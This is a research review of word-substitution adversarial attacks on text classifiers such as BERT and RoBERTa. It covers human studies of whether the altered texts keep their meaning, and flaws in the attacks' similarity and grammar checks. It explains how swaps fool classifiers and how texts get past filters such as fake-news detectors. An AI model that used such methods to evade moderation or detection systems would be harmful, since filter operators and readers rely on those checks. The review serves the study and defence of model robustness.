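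A chat model could also supply the replacements. Unlike BERT with the word masked, it can be given the original sentence and an instruction to keep the meaning, though it may not follow that instruction. Singh and colleagues suggest Llama or Mixtral, which would require more computation.

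## What human readers said about the altered texts

These attacks use automatic constraints as a substitute for human readers, and the teams that built them seldom consulted many people. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) reviewed 15 papers that had introduced attacks on text. Three had used no readers, and eight had used between two and six. TextBugger was an exception, with 297 readers.

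Readers also did different tasks in different studies. In some, they assigned each text to a class, which tests whether the attack preserved the label. In others, they judged whether the change had kept the meaning, or whether the text looked altered. An attack can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

### Ratings collected by the attacks' authors

In early tests, readers sorted news items altered by HotFlip by topic almost as accurately as unaltered ones. Alzantot and colleagues showed 20 volunteers 100 film reviews altered by their genetic attack, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original sentiment. They give no figure for unaltered reviews, so some of the other 7.7% may be ordinary disagreement about what a reviewer thought.

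The volunteers also rated how much 100 altered reviews differed from their originals, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average rating was 2.23. Alzantot and colleagues call this a small difference, but it is only slightly on the similar side of the scale's midpoint, 2.5.

Jin and colleagues had two university-educated native English speakers judge TextFooler's output on each task. The judges saw 100 altered film-review sentences that had fooled an LSTM and 100 altered entailment examples that had fooled BERT. When they rated similarity to the original, "similar" counted as 1, "ambiguous" as 0.5 and "dissimilar" as 0.

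| | Film reviews (MR) | Entailment (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|
| Altered text gets the same label as the original | 92% | 85% |
| Average similarity to the original | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Grammar of the originals, from 1 to 5 | 4.22 | 4.50 |
| Grammar of the altered texts | 4.01 | 4.27 |

The 92% figure is based on 100 texts, so its margin of error is about five points. The similarity score is also hard to interpret, because 0.91 could mean that 9% of the answers were "dissimilar" and the rest "similar", or that 18% were "ambiguous" and the rest "similar". The lower agreement on SNLI is to be expected, since changing "kid" to "girl" can change the correct answer in that task.

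Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, tested a white-box attack that finds the nearest point on the boundary between two classes, then picks the WordNet synonym that moves the text's vector furthest towards it. Five crowd workers rated each text in a sample of 100 altered texts and their originals from each of two datasets. As a control, some comparisons paired an original with an exact copy of itself.

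| | IMDB reviews | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label, originals | 92% | 90% |
| Correct label, altered texts | 90% | 81% |
| Similarity of an exact copy, from 1 to 5 | 4.13 | 4.96 |
| Similarity of an altered text | 3.40 | 3.29 |
| Likelihood that a machine changed it, from 1 to 5, originals | 2.59 | 2.18 |
| The same, altered texts | 3.14 | 3.16 |

When workers compared identical film reviews, they rated their similarity at 4.13 on average instead of 5. The reviews average 258 words, and Meng and Wattenhofer suggest that this length made it hard to tell whether two were the same. A high similarity score for a long text may therefore mean only that nobody read it closely. The swaps lowered similarity scores by 0.73 points for reviews and 1.67 for news, compared with exact copies.

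The attack changed only about 3% of the words in a review but around 15% in a news item. In one headline, it replaced "Osaka school killer" with "Osaka school slayer", which changed the classifier's label from World to Sports. Meng and Wattenhofer conclude that people find the altered texts hard to recognise. Their conclusion fits the reviews, but it fits the news items less well, where readers' accuracy fell by nine points.

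### Asking whether the change kept the meaning

Morris and colleagues thought the question readers were asked was part of the problem. Mechanical Turk, the website where they recruited readers, offers a ready-made form that asks how similar two sentences are. People tend to give high scores to sentences that share most of their words, even when the meanings differ. A synonym attack leaves most words unchanged, so the altered sentence can score high even if its meaning has changed.

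They instead showed readers the two texts side by side with the differences highlighted, and asked them to rate their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They collected ten ratings for each of 100 successful adversarial examples per combination of attack and dataset. They proposed that a change preserves meaning if its average rating is at least 4 ("agree").

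Readers gave TextFooler's texts an average score of 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, on a scale where 3 means "not sure". They therefore leaned slightly towards accepting TextFooler's changes and slightly against accepting the genetic attack's. TextFooler scored lowest on Yelp reviews, at 3.05, and scored 3.41 and 3.37 on the two sets of film reviews. Much tighter constraints raised the averages to about 4, but few attacks succeeded under them.

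Readers often disagreed. On average, about five of the ten chose the most common answer for a text. The overall averages are fairly reliable because they combine many answers, but they don't show how many texts reached 4.

Some of the failures are obvious without a survey. One critic wrote that Jagger, Stoppard and the director Michael Apted "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride", which TextFooler changed to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Another review called a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable". TextFooler replaced "hardly" with "just", and BERT's classification changed from negative to positive, with 99.8% confidence. The new sentence does sound more favourable, so it is debatable whether BERT made a mistake.

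Morris and colleagues also mixed altered film-review sentences with real ones and asked readers which were computer-altered. They used only this dataset because judging long texts takes too much time. The readers were right 69.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%:

| | Readers answered "real" | Readers answered "computer-altered" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 answers on original texts | 814 | 186 |
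| 1,000 answers on altered texts | 430 | 570 |

Readers missed 43% of the texts altered by TextFooler and wrongly suspected nearly a fifth of the originals. When they called a text altered, they were right about three-quarters of the time.

### One swap at a time

A reader who compares two long texts may overlook a bad swap. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021), readers judged single swaps instead. The swaps came from four attacks on BERT, run on news items and Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words. For each attack, readers rated 100 word pairs without context and another 100 swaps shown in an 11-word stretch of the text, with the changed word highlighted. Ten readers judged each word pair, and five judged each swap in context.

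The scale ran from 1 (strongly disagree that the change preserves the meaning) to 7 (strongly agree), with 5 for "somewhat agree".

| Attack | Average, words alone | Average, in context | Share above 5, in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

PWWS's score fell by more than a point when readers saw the surrounding words, because its WordNet synonyms often have the wrong sense for the sentence. BAE and BERT-Attack did worst. They take their candidates from BERT's predictions, which can fit the sentence without meaning the same as the word they replace.

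Readers can also confuse whether a word fits a sentence with whether it preserves the meaning. Hauser and colleagues included pairs with obvious answers, such as "good" and "bad", to check that people were paying attention. In a trial run, a surprising number of workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves a sentence's meaning. The instructions for the real survey therefore explained that both words fit into "Today was a … day" but that the meaning changes.

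### From bad swaps to invalid attacks

Most attacks change several words. To estimate how many whole texts keep their meaning, Hauser and colleagues called an attack valid only if every one of its swaps is acceptable. Let $p(i)$ be the share of successful attacks that change exactly $i$ words, and let $p$ be the share of single swaps that readers accept. If swaps are independent of one another, then

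$$P(\text{valid})\approx\sum_{i=1}^{N}p(i)\,p^{\,i}$$

where $N$ is the largest number of words the attack may change. For TextFooler, $p$ is about 0.24, and the chance that every swap is acceptable falls quickly:

| Words changed | Chance that all swaps are acceptable |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24% |
| 2 | 5.8% |
| 3 | 1.4% |
| 5 | 0.08% |

Suppose that 10% of successful attacks change one word, 10% change two, 20% change three and 60% change five (an invented mix). The formula then gives

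$$0.10(0.24)+0.10(0.24)^2+0.20(0.24)^3+0.60(0.24)^5\approx 0.033$$

or 3.3%. Nearly three-quarters of that comes from the attacks that changed a single word, so the answer depends mostly on how common those are. When Hauser and colleagues collected TextFooler's output on the training data, 11% of the altered news items and 26% of the altered Yelp reviews differed from the original by only one or two words.

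With the real distributions, they estimated that the share of successful attacks that were valid was about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and around 1% for BAE. Their claim that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning comes from these estimates.

Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that the swaps in a text are not independent, and argue that the true share of valid attacks is probably even lower than their estimate. First, a reader who sees several changes in a sentence is less likely to accept the whole, even if each change would pass alone. Second, three of the four attacks choose the last swap for its similarity to the original, which makes it milder than the earlier ones. The second argument doesn't work for one-word attacks, which supply most of the total, because their only swap is also their last and so should be better than average.

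Dependence can also push the estimate up. Some texts offer many good synonyms and others offer few, so acceptable swaps may cluster in the same texts. Suppose readers would accept 40% of the swaps in half the texts and 8% in the other half. The average is still 24%, and the estimate for the invented mix above rises only from 3.3% to 4.2%. Even in the extreme case, where the swaps in a text are either all acceptable or all unacceptable and this doesn't depend on the number of swaps, only 24% of the attacks would be valid.

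Readers seem to rate whole texts higher than single swaps, which counts against the stricter assumption that one poor swap makes the whole text invalid. TextFooler's average of 3.47 for single swaps in context is 41% of the way up a seven-point scale, while Morris and colleagues' 3.28 for whole texts is 57% of the way up a five-point one. The two surveys used different texts, so the comparison is rough, but it makes sense that one odd word matters less in a whole review than in an 11-word fragment. The 96% to 99% is better understood as the share of attacks with at least one swap that readers would reject.

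### Nine attacks and 378 readers

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the broadest of these studies. They used nine word-based attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, because ready-to-use DistilBERT models were available for three sets of film and business reviews. From more than 25,000 successful adversarial examples, they picked about 3,200, none longer than 50 words. They recruited 378 readers, 178 through advertisements on sites such as LinkedIn and 200 through Prolific, a website for paid surveys.

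Each reader first saw five altered and five unaltered texts, one at a time, in random order, and never two versions of the same text. For each one, the reader chose a sentiment, rated how clear it was and decided whether a computer had altered the text. The reader then saw four more altered texts, first alone with the number of changed words given, and then beside their originals.

Readers gave the correct label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals. Dyrmishi and colleagues emphasise that readers would put 28.14% of the altered texts in the wrong class, but readers also disagreed with the dataset on 11.22% of texts that nobody had touched. The difference that the swaps made is about 17 points. It was very uneven:

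| Attack | Correct label | Suspected of being altered | Meaning preserved, from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA (improved genetic attack) | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov (an early greedy attack) | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA (faster genetic attack) | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| Particle swarm with sememes | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
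| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |

For the first four attacks, the difference from unaltered texts was not statistically significant. Readers agreed with the original label of BAE's and CLARE's texts only slightly more often than chance. Both attacks choose words for how well they fit the context, so many of their reported successes must be cases in which the sentiment changed and the classifier was right to change its answer. Their texts were also among the least suspicious, because they read smoothly.

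Overall, readers suspected that 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals had been altered. In the altered texts they suspected, they picked out 45.28% of the changed words. When Dyrmishi and colleagues told them how many words to look for, they found 52.38%.

Readers became suspicious mainly when a text was unclear. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they rated "not clear" but only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear", not much more than the share of unaltered texts they suspected. Their command of English mattered less than one might expect. Native speakers suspected 57.0% of the altered texts, readers with professional proficiency 64.6%, and those with limited proficiency 54.8%. The three groups were almost equally good at identifying the sentiment.

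The grammar results are odd and may come from a mix-up in the data. According to the paper, readers suspected 44.6% of the altered texts in which they saw grammatical errors but 73.0% of those in which they saw none, and they saw fewer errors in texts with more changed words. But the questionnaire asked whether the text *respects* grammar rules. If the analysis counted "yes" as a report of errors, both results should be reversed: readers were more suspicious of texts they found ungrammatical and saw more errors in texts with more changed words, as one would expect.

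The figures for individual attacks follow the same pattern. When readers saw only the altered text, they supposedly found errors most often in CLARE's output (53.8%) and least often in BERT-Attack's (23.7%). When they saw the original beside it and judged whether the attack had added errors, the order reversed, with 16.4% for CLARE and 55.4% for BERT-Attack.

The length of the texts and the size of the changes affect how far the results apply. The 50-word limit excludes long reviews, in which Meng and Wattenhofer's workers had trouble recognising even an exact copy. Dyrmishi and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of texts at each level of change, in steps of 5% of the words up to a maximum of 40%, but the answers were concentrated at the higher levels. Of the 192 answers on TextFooler's texts in the first part, 149 concerned texts with more than 20% of their words changed. By comparison,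 TextFooler had changed an average of 16.7% of the words in film-review sentences when attacking BERT.

When a larger share of the words was changed, readers were more suspicious and the texts were less clear and preserved less of their meaning, so the study probably makes typical attacks look somewhat more conspicuous than they are. The effect can't be large for TextFooler, because Morris and colleagues used its successful attacks without selecting among them, and their readers suspected 57% of the altered texts, close to the 61.5% in this study. The faster and improved genetic attacks had an advantage in this comparison because they may change at most 20% of the words. The share of words changed had no measurable effect on whether readers chose the correct label.

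### When people write the attacks

Word swaps could be poor because of the programs that choose them or because the task itself is too hard. To find out which, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues had 43 crowd workers attack a RoBERTa classifier by hand (*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, 2021). The workers could replace single words in a film review but not add or delete any. A web page coloured the words by their importance to the classifier and showed the classifier's new answer after every change.

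Workers first practised with looser rules. They fooled the classifier 80% of the time when they wrote a misleading review from scratch, and 86% of the time when they could swap words in an existing review without regard for meaning or grammar. When they were told to preserve both, they succeeded on only 48.8% of 170 reviews. Researchers with experience in language processing did even worse.

Mozes and colleagues then ran four programs on the same reviews and had a separate group of readers rate the sentiment of all the results.

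| Attacker | Success rate | Successful attacks that kept the sentiment | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 11 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
| BAE, replacing words only | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| Particle swarm with sememes | 100% | 82% | 140,956 |

The query counts are for successful attacks that kept the sentiment. People fooled the classifier about half the time, but in many of those cases they also changed the review's meaning. Multiplying the first two columns suggests that they found a real error in roughly 28% of the reviews, while TextFooler found one in about 92%. These figures are approximate because the analysis left out texts whose average rating was exactly neutral.

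The likely reason people preserved the text's sentiment less well than a program, despite understanding it, is that they made fewer attempts. Replacing a strongly positive or negative word is the quickest way to change the classifier's answer, and someone who tries a dozen changes will often end up doing that. TextFooler can test hundreds of swaps until one affects the classifier but not the reader. Mozes and colleagues accept that this makes the comparison of success rates uneven. The query count also slightly overstates the workers' efficiency, since it leaves out the queries that produced the colours. Using fewer queries did not save the workers time, as they took an average of 111 minutes over the final set of four reviews.

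Among the attacks that fooled the classifier and kept the sentiment, people's texts were no more natural than the programs'. On a five-point scale, the average naturalness rating fell from that of the original reviews by 0.50 points for people's texts and 0.67 for TextFooler's, which is not a significant difference. Replacing words one at a time while preserving a text's meaning, grammar and naturalness is evidently hard for both people and programs. Mozes and colleagues suggest letting attackers rewrite whole phrases instead.

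### Why the studies seem to disagree

TextFooler appears in most of these studies, so its results can be set side by side:

| Study | What readers judged | Result for TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Sentiment of a sentence | 92% kept the label |
| Mozes and colleagues | Sentiment of a review | 93% kept the label |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Sentiment of a short text | 85.9% labelled correctly |
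| Jin and colleagues | Similarity of two sentences | 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Whether the changes keep the meaning | 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Whether the text keeps the meaning | 2.47 on a scale from 1 to 4 |
| Hauser and colleagues | Whether one swap keeps the meaning | 3.47 on a scale from 1 to 7 |

The studies agree quite well about the label. In two small samples and one large one, readers labeled between 86% and 93% of the altered texts correctly, and people don't reach 100% on unaltered reviews either. Apart from Jin's similarity score, the studies also agree reasonably well about meaning. The last three averages lie 57%, 49% and 41% of the way up their scales, which amounts to "not sure" or a little worse.

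The wording of the questions explains part of the gap between those scores and Jin's 0.91, as Morris and colleagues suspected. Alzantot's volunteers, who judged similarity, placed the genetic attack's texts 59% of the way towards "very similar". Morris's readers, who judged whether the changes preserved the meaning, placed them 43% of the way towards "strongly agree". But Jin's figure is unusually high even for a question about similarity, as Meng and Wattenhofer's similarity ratings are also about 60%. Jin had two judges and only three possible answers, so lenient judging could account for the high score.

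A review in Mozes's study shows that a word substitution can change what a text says without changing its correct label. The reviewer wondered how big stars could appear in "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen". TextFooler reversed the remark by changing "dullest" to "neatest". Readers still rated the review 1.0 for sentiment, the most negative score available, presumably because the rest of it was clearly negative. RoBERTa wrongly classified the review as positive, so the attack caused a real error even though "neatest" is not a synonym for "dullest".

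Most of TextFooler's successes on reviews are real mistakes by the classifier, even though the swaps are often poor synonyms, so Hauser's estimate doesn't imply that 96% of TextFooler's successes are false alarms. To show that a sentiment classifier has made an error, it is enough that the correct label stays the same. Claiming that the classifier treats equivalent texts differently also requires the meaning to stay the same, and most of the attacks can't support that claim. In entailment, the two requirements are nearly the same because one changed detail can alter the correct answer.

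Some papers treat an unchanged label as an unchanged meaning. *Double Perturbation* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) reports that 85% of sentences kept the same meaning after a single synonym swap, but its annotators judged only sentiment. The paper's attack first rewrites a test sentence slightly, then looks for a version in which one fixed swap, such as "bad" for "unhealthy" or the reverse, changes the classifier's answer. In the versions that fooled the classifier, the swap left the annotators' label unchanged only 71% of the time. The same swap can preserve the correct label in one sentence and change it in another, so a search for changes in the classifier's answer will also find sentences in which the correct answer changes.

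### Does an attack have to go unnoticed?

Readers suspected more than half of the altered texts in Dyrmishi's study. How much that matters is a matter of dispute. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) treats it as necessary that people cannot easily notice an attack, while accepting that human checks are slow and expensive. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) writes the usual compromise as

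$$\mathcal{G}(x,\tilde{x})\le\epsilon$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is an automatic measure that stands in for the difference a person would perceive between the original $x$ and the altered text $\tilde{x}$.

Papers on these attacks now use the word "imperceptible" rather loosely. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) distinguishes visual imperceptibility, where the altered text looks much the same as the original, from semantic imperceptibility, where it means the same. A good synonym swap is imperceptible only in the semantic sense, and even a reader who has never seen the original may find the new word odd.

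In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues accepted visible errors in texts used to train a more robust model. But they argued that an attack on a real system should go unnoticed and use correct grammar, because people and grammar checkers easily catch invalid words. Spammers who broke up suspicious words with punctuation are a counterexample, since their messages only had to get past the filter and remain readable.

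Gilmer and colleagues objected to adopting any such rule by default. They argued that anyone who studies a particular set of rules as a security problem should give at least one convincing example, preferably from real life, of an attacker who would face those rules. On this view, researchers need a reason to require that changes go unnoticed, just as they need one to omit that requirement. Chen and colleagues asked about the requirement in the title of a 2022 paper, "Why should adversarial perturbations be imperceptible?", which Dyrmishi and colleagues cite.

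Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that fake news, hate speech, spam and phishing must still influence a reader after passing the filter. An altered text therefore fails if readers no longer understand it as intended or if they recognise it as machine-made. In one of their examples, an attack got a fake news story past a detector by changing the names in it, one of them to "Donald Hobo", but the altered story was unlikely to deceive anyone.

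The argument is strongest for deception, because a phishing email fails if strange wording makes the recipient doubt that it came from the bank. It is weaker for abuse. An insult with an odd synonym or a misspelling can still hurt the reader, who has no reason to care whether the sender was evading a filter. The message must keep its hateful meaning but need not look unaltered. Dyrmishi and colleagues themselves say that the right criteria depend on the threat, and they make an exception for systems that neither involve nor affect people.

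Their figures also show the limits of human checking as a defence. The readers knew some of the texts were altered and were looking for them, and they still suspected 21.43% of the ordinary ones. Suppose a moderator who flags texts at the same rates reads 10,000 comments, of which 100 are adversarial. The moderator would flag about 60 of those 100 and about 2,100 of the other 9,900, so fewer than 3% of the flagged comments would be attacks.

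## Why the automatic checks on meaning and grammar failed

Most of the attacks that did badly with readers had checked that each altered text was similar in meaning to the original before accepting it. Such a check fails if its threshold is too low, or if the similarity score correlates so weakly with meaning that no threshold would work.

An attack's search makes either fault worse. In an invented example, an attack tries 100 swaps, of which 10 keep the meaning. The check accepts 9 of those 10 and 30 of the other 90. If the classifier changes its answer for 10% of the accepted swaps that keep the meaning and 30% of those that change it, the attack finds about one adversarial example that keeps the meaning and nine that don't. Most of the examples are bad even though the check removed two-thirds of the bad swaps, because a swap that changes the meaning is more likely to change the classifier's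 answer.

### Where the thresholds came from

These are the minimum cosine similarities that later studies list for the main attacks:

| Attack | Old and new word | Old and new text |
|---|---|---|
| PWWS | none | none |
| Genetic attack | 0.75 | none |
| TextFooler | 0.5 | 0.878 |
| BERT-Attack | none | 0.2 |
| CLARE | none | 0.7 |
| BAE | none | 0.936 |

Several of these figures differ from the ones in the original papers. Jin and colleagues state that TextFooler requires a word similarity of 0.7. According to a comment in TextAttack's code, the program they released uses 0.5, and later studies follow the program. The genetic attack's limit appears in some accounts as a squared distance of 0.5, which is the same rule in other units. For vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1, as Morris and colleagues show,

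$$\|u-v\|^2 = 2-2\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so a squared distance of 0.5 is a cosine of 0.75.

TextFooler's sentence threshold comes from a programming error. Angular similarity turns the angle between two vectors, in radians, into a score between 0 and 1:

$$1-\frac{\theta}{\pi}$$

Angular similarity is $1-\theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two sentence embeddings, but TextFooler's code left out the division by $\pi$ and required $1-\theta\ge 0.5$. This limited the angle to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, which corresponds to a true angular similarity of $1-0.5/\pi\approx 0.841$ and a cosine similarity of $\cos 0.5\approx 0.878$. With the division, a threshold of 0.5 would have allowed angles up to 90 degrees and blocked almost nothing, so the error made the check stricter.

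BAE builds on the same program. It gives a threshold of 0.8, which without the division by π allows an angle of 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. That angle corresponds to an angular similarity of 0.936 and a cosine of 0.980. TextAttack uses 0.936 as the cosine threshold, which allows an angle of about 21 degrees.

BERT-Attack's cosine similarity threshold varied by dataset. One of its authors told TextAttack's developers by email that the team used 0.4 to 0.7 for datasets like IMDB and 0 to 0.2 for datasets like MultiNLI, and applied the threshold only to finished texts. TextAttack settled on 0.2 for all datasets, which allows an angle of up to 78 degrees between the embeddings of the original and altered texts.

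A stricter sentence threshold lowers the success rate, but it doesn't necessarily improve the swaps. Hauser and colleagues ran the library's versions of both BERT-based attacks on news items. BERT-Attack succeeded 79% of the time, and BAE, which has the stricter threshold, succeeded 14% of the time. Yet the readers in the study accepted even fewer of BAE's swaps than of BERT-Attack's.

### Comparing with the wrong text

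TextFooler compares each new version with the one just before it. If every swap may turn the sentence's vector by 29 degrees, three swaps could turn it by 86 degrees, for a cosine of about 0.07 with the original. Hauser and colleagues measured how much the attack depends on this by changing only the sentence check:

| Sentence check | Success on AG News | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 91.4% |
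| Against the previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| Against the original text | 25.0% | 49.2% |

With the same threshold of 0.878, the check blocked most attacks when it compared each version with the original, but almost none when it compared neighbouring versions.

The similarity check could have almost no effect on short texts. It scores a window of 15 words around the swap. In an email that TextAttack quotes, one of BAE's authors explained that BAE kept most of TextFooler's settings and lowered the threshold to 0.1 for inputs shorter than the window, so the check accepted nearly any change. If TextFooler's program did the same, this would explain why Jin's team found that removing the check made hardly any difference on SNLI, where the edited sentences average eight words.

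### Candidate lists with few synonyms

A check matters less if the attack proposes good replacements. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examined the replacements that attacks propose, using AG News items that had fooled a BERT classifier.

PWWS replaces words with synonyms from WordNet, but it pools the synonyms of every sense of a word. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion of something, and WordNet lists "commend" as a synonym for that sense. It also lists "urge", but for a different sense, as when a travel agent recommends staying at home. PWWS may therefore produce "I highly urge it".

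Of 26,600 replacements that PWWS made in 4,140 news items, only 20.2% were synonyms that matched the original word's sense in context. Another 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense of the word, and about 3.8% were other forms of the same word. For example, PWWS changed the headline "Ky. Company Wins Grant to Study Peptides" to "Ky. Company profits yield to bailiwick Peptides". Chiang and Lee used an automatic tool to identify each word's sense, so some of the mismatches may be the tool's mistakes. But Hauser's readers gave a similar result, accepting 13% of PWWS's replacements in context.

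For the other sources of candidates, Chiang and Lee took the words that TextFooler had changed, listed 30 candidates for each, and sorted them with WordNet. These are the average numbers per list:

| Type of candidate | Counter-fitted embeddings | BERT, word hidden | BERT, word visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym, right sense | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Synonym, wrong sense | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Antonym | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
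| Another form of the word | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| Anything else | 27.22 | 28.93 | 27.99 |

Even the counter-fitted embeddings produced a synonym with the right sense for only about one word in five. Their candidates for "team" in a news item about private spaceflight included "squad" and "group", but also "appliance", "chore" and "pc".

WordNet is a strict standard, because it doesn't list every fair substitute for a word as a synonym. Nobody asked people to rate the candidates in the last row. In Hauser's survey, readers accepted about 24% of TextFooler's swaps, although right-sense synonyms make up less than 1% of the list. So some of the words in the last row must be acceptable, or TextFooler's checks must remove many of the bad ones. Probably both are true.

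### What word similarity can separate

A minimum word similarity works only if good replacements score higher than bad ones. To test this, Chiang and Lee measured how well a threshold on counter-fitted similarity separates right-sense synonyms from each type of bad replacement. Precision is the share of accepted words that are right-sense synonyms, and recall is the share of right-sense synonyms accepted. The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes performance across all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect test and 0.5 for guessing.

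| Type of bad replacement | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms in the wrong sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The word-similarity check catches most unrelated words. It also catches antonyms, which counter-fitting was designed to separate. It barely distinguishes the senses of a word, because they share a single vector. In the last row, it does worse than guessing because "recommends" is closer to "recommend" than "commend" is. Raising the threshold therefore removes true synonyms before it removes changes of tense or number.

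### Sentence encoders and antonyms

The sentence check uses context, so it should catch what the word check misses. Chiang and Lee tested it on the same news items. They replaced one to ten of the words that TextFooler had changed, using one type of replacement at a time, and measured the USE similarity to the original.

The sentence encoder gave antonyms almost the same similarity scores as synonyms, and it scored synonyms for the wrong sense of a word the same as those for the right sense. Other forms of the same word scored highest. Even when the substitutes were random common words, the average score was roughly 0.80 or more. The scores for the different types of substitution overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. Other sentence encoders behaved similarly, and encoding the whole text instead of a 15-word window raised the scores further. Chiang and Lee don't find this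 surprising, because most encoders never learn to distinguish sentences that share nearly all their words.

An attack can therefore fool the similarity check instead of the classifier. Morris's *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* gives an example from entailment. The first sentence describes two bearded men sitting side by side, and the second, "Two men are sitting down", follows from it. Changing the second sentence to "Two women are standing down" changed the model's answer from entailment to contradiction, which is the correct answer for the new sentence. USE gave the two versions a similarity of 0.93, above TextFooler's threshold, so an attack would have wrongly counted this answer as an error by the entailment model. Morris calls this a second-order adversarial example because the mistake was made by the model enforcing the constraint.

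To find out how often this can happen, Morris attacked the similarity models directly, replacing at least three words with antonyms and looking for versions that still scored above the threshold. At every threshold, an ordinary synonym attack on the classifiers succeeded more than twice as often as this attack on the similarity models. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* infers that most published adversarial examples may be real classifier errors, and that USE is an effective constraint.

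That conclusion overrates USE. Chiang and Lee object that Morris's program replaced words that suited an attack on the encoder, whereas a real attack replaces words that matter to the classifier. The antonym attack also needs at least three words with antonyms in WordNet, which many short sentences may not contain.

The appendix to Morris's paper measures how often the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) scores a true paraphrase higher than a false one. Guessing would give 50%. USE did so 82.7% of the time on ordinary pairs of questions from Quora, but only 60.8% of the time on PAWS, a dataset whose false paraphrases share most of their words with the original. On SNLI sentences that Morris had altered with synonyms or antonyms, the figure was 63.5%. BERTScore, which compares texts word by word using BERT's vectors, did better than USE on PAWS (66.2%) and the altered SNLI sentences (71.0%),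 but worse when the attacks ran against it.

### Errors that a grammar checker misses

TextFooler's part-of-speech check accepts "knew" as a replacement for "know" because both are verbs. Morris and colleagues ran LanguageTool, a free grammar checker with thousands of hand-written rules, on texts from TextFooler and the genetic attack. It found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were errors that people seldom make. Across 3,115 examples, the wrong verb form after "to", as in "want to knew", appeared twice in the originals and 123 times in the altered versions.

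LanguageTool's error counts are probably too low. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which LanguageTool had found no errors and changed the verbs by a rule that always makes a correct sentence ungrammatical. They changed an average of 4.37 verbs per item, but LanguageTool flagged an average of only 0.97 errors.

### A stricter TextFooler

Morris and colleagues tried to fix TextFooler by using human judgments to set its similarity thresholds. They showed people pairs of words, asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and used the answers to choose a minimum word similarity of 0.9. With that limit, they generated texts at five sentence similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had ten people rate each of 100 examples per threshold. At 0.98, readers on average agreed that the meaning was the same. The new attack, TFAdjusted, keeps TextFooler's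 search but uses both thresholds and rejects any text in which LanguageTool finds a new error.

(The 0.98 isn't on the same scale as TextFooler's 0.878. Morris's team set it on a version of BERT trained to score sentence similarity, although Chiang and Lee list it as a USE threshold.)

Readers rated only the film and business reviews, from 1 to 5:

| Dataset | Meaning, TextFooler | Meaning, TFAdjusted | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted |
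|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

TFAdjusted's altered texts were also harder to spot. Readers told real film-review sentences from altered ones 69.2% of the time when TextFooler had made the changes, but only 58.8% of the time when TFAdjusted had. Morris and colleagues conclude that classifiers are fairly robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. Of the ten randomly chosen film-review sentences they list, TextFooler succeeded on nine and TFAdjusted on one, by changing a film's "clever bits" to "clever traits".

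To see which check did the work, they removed one at a time. The table gives the attack's success rate:

| Check removed | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| Grammar | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Sentence similarity | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| Word similarity | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |

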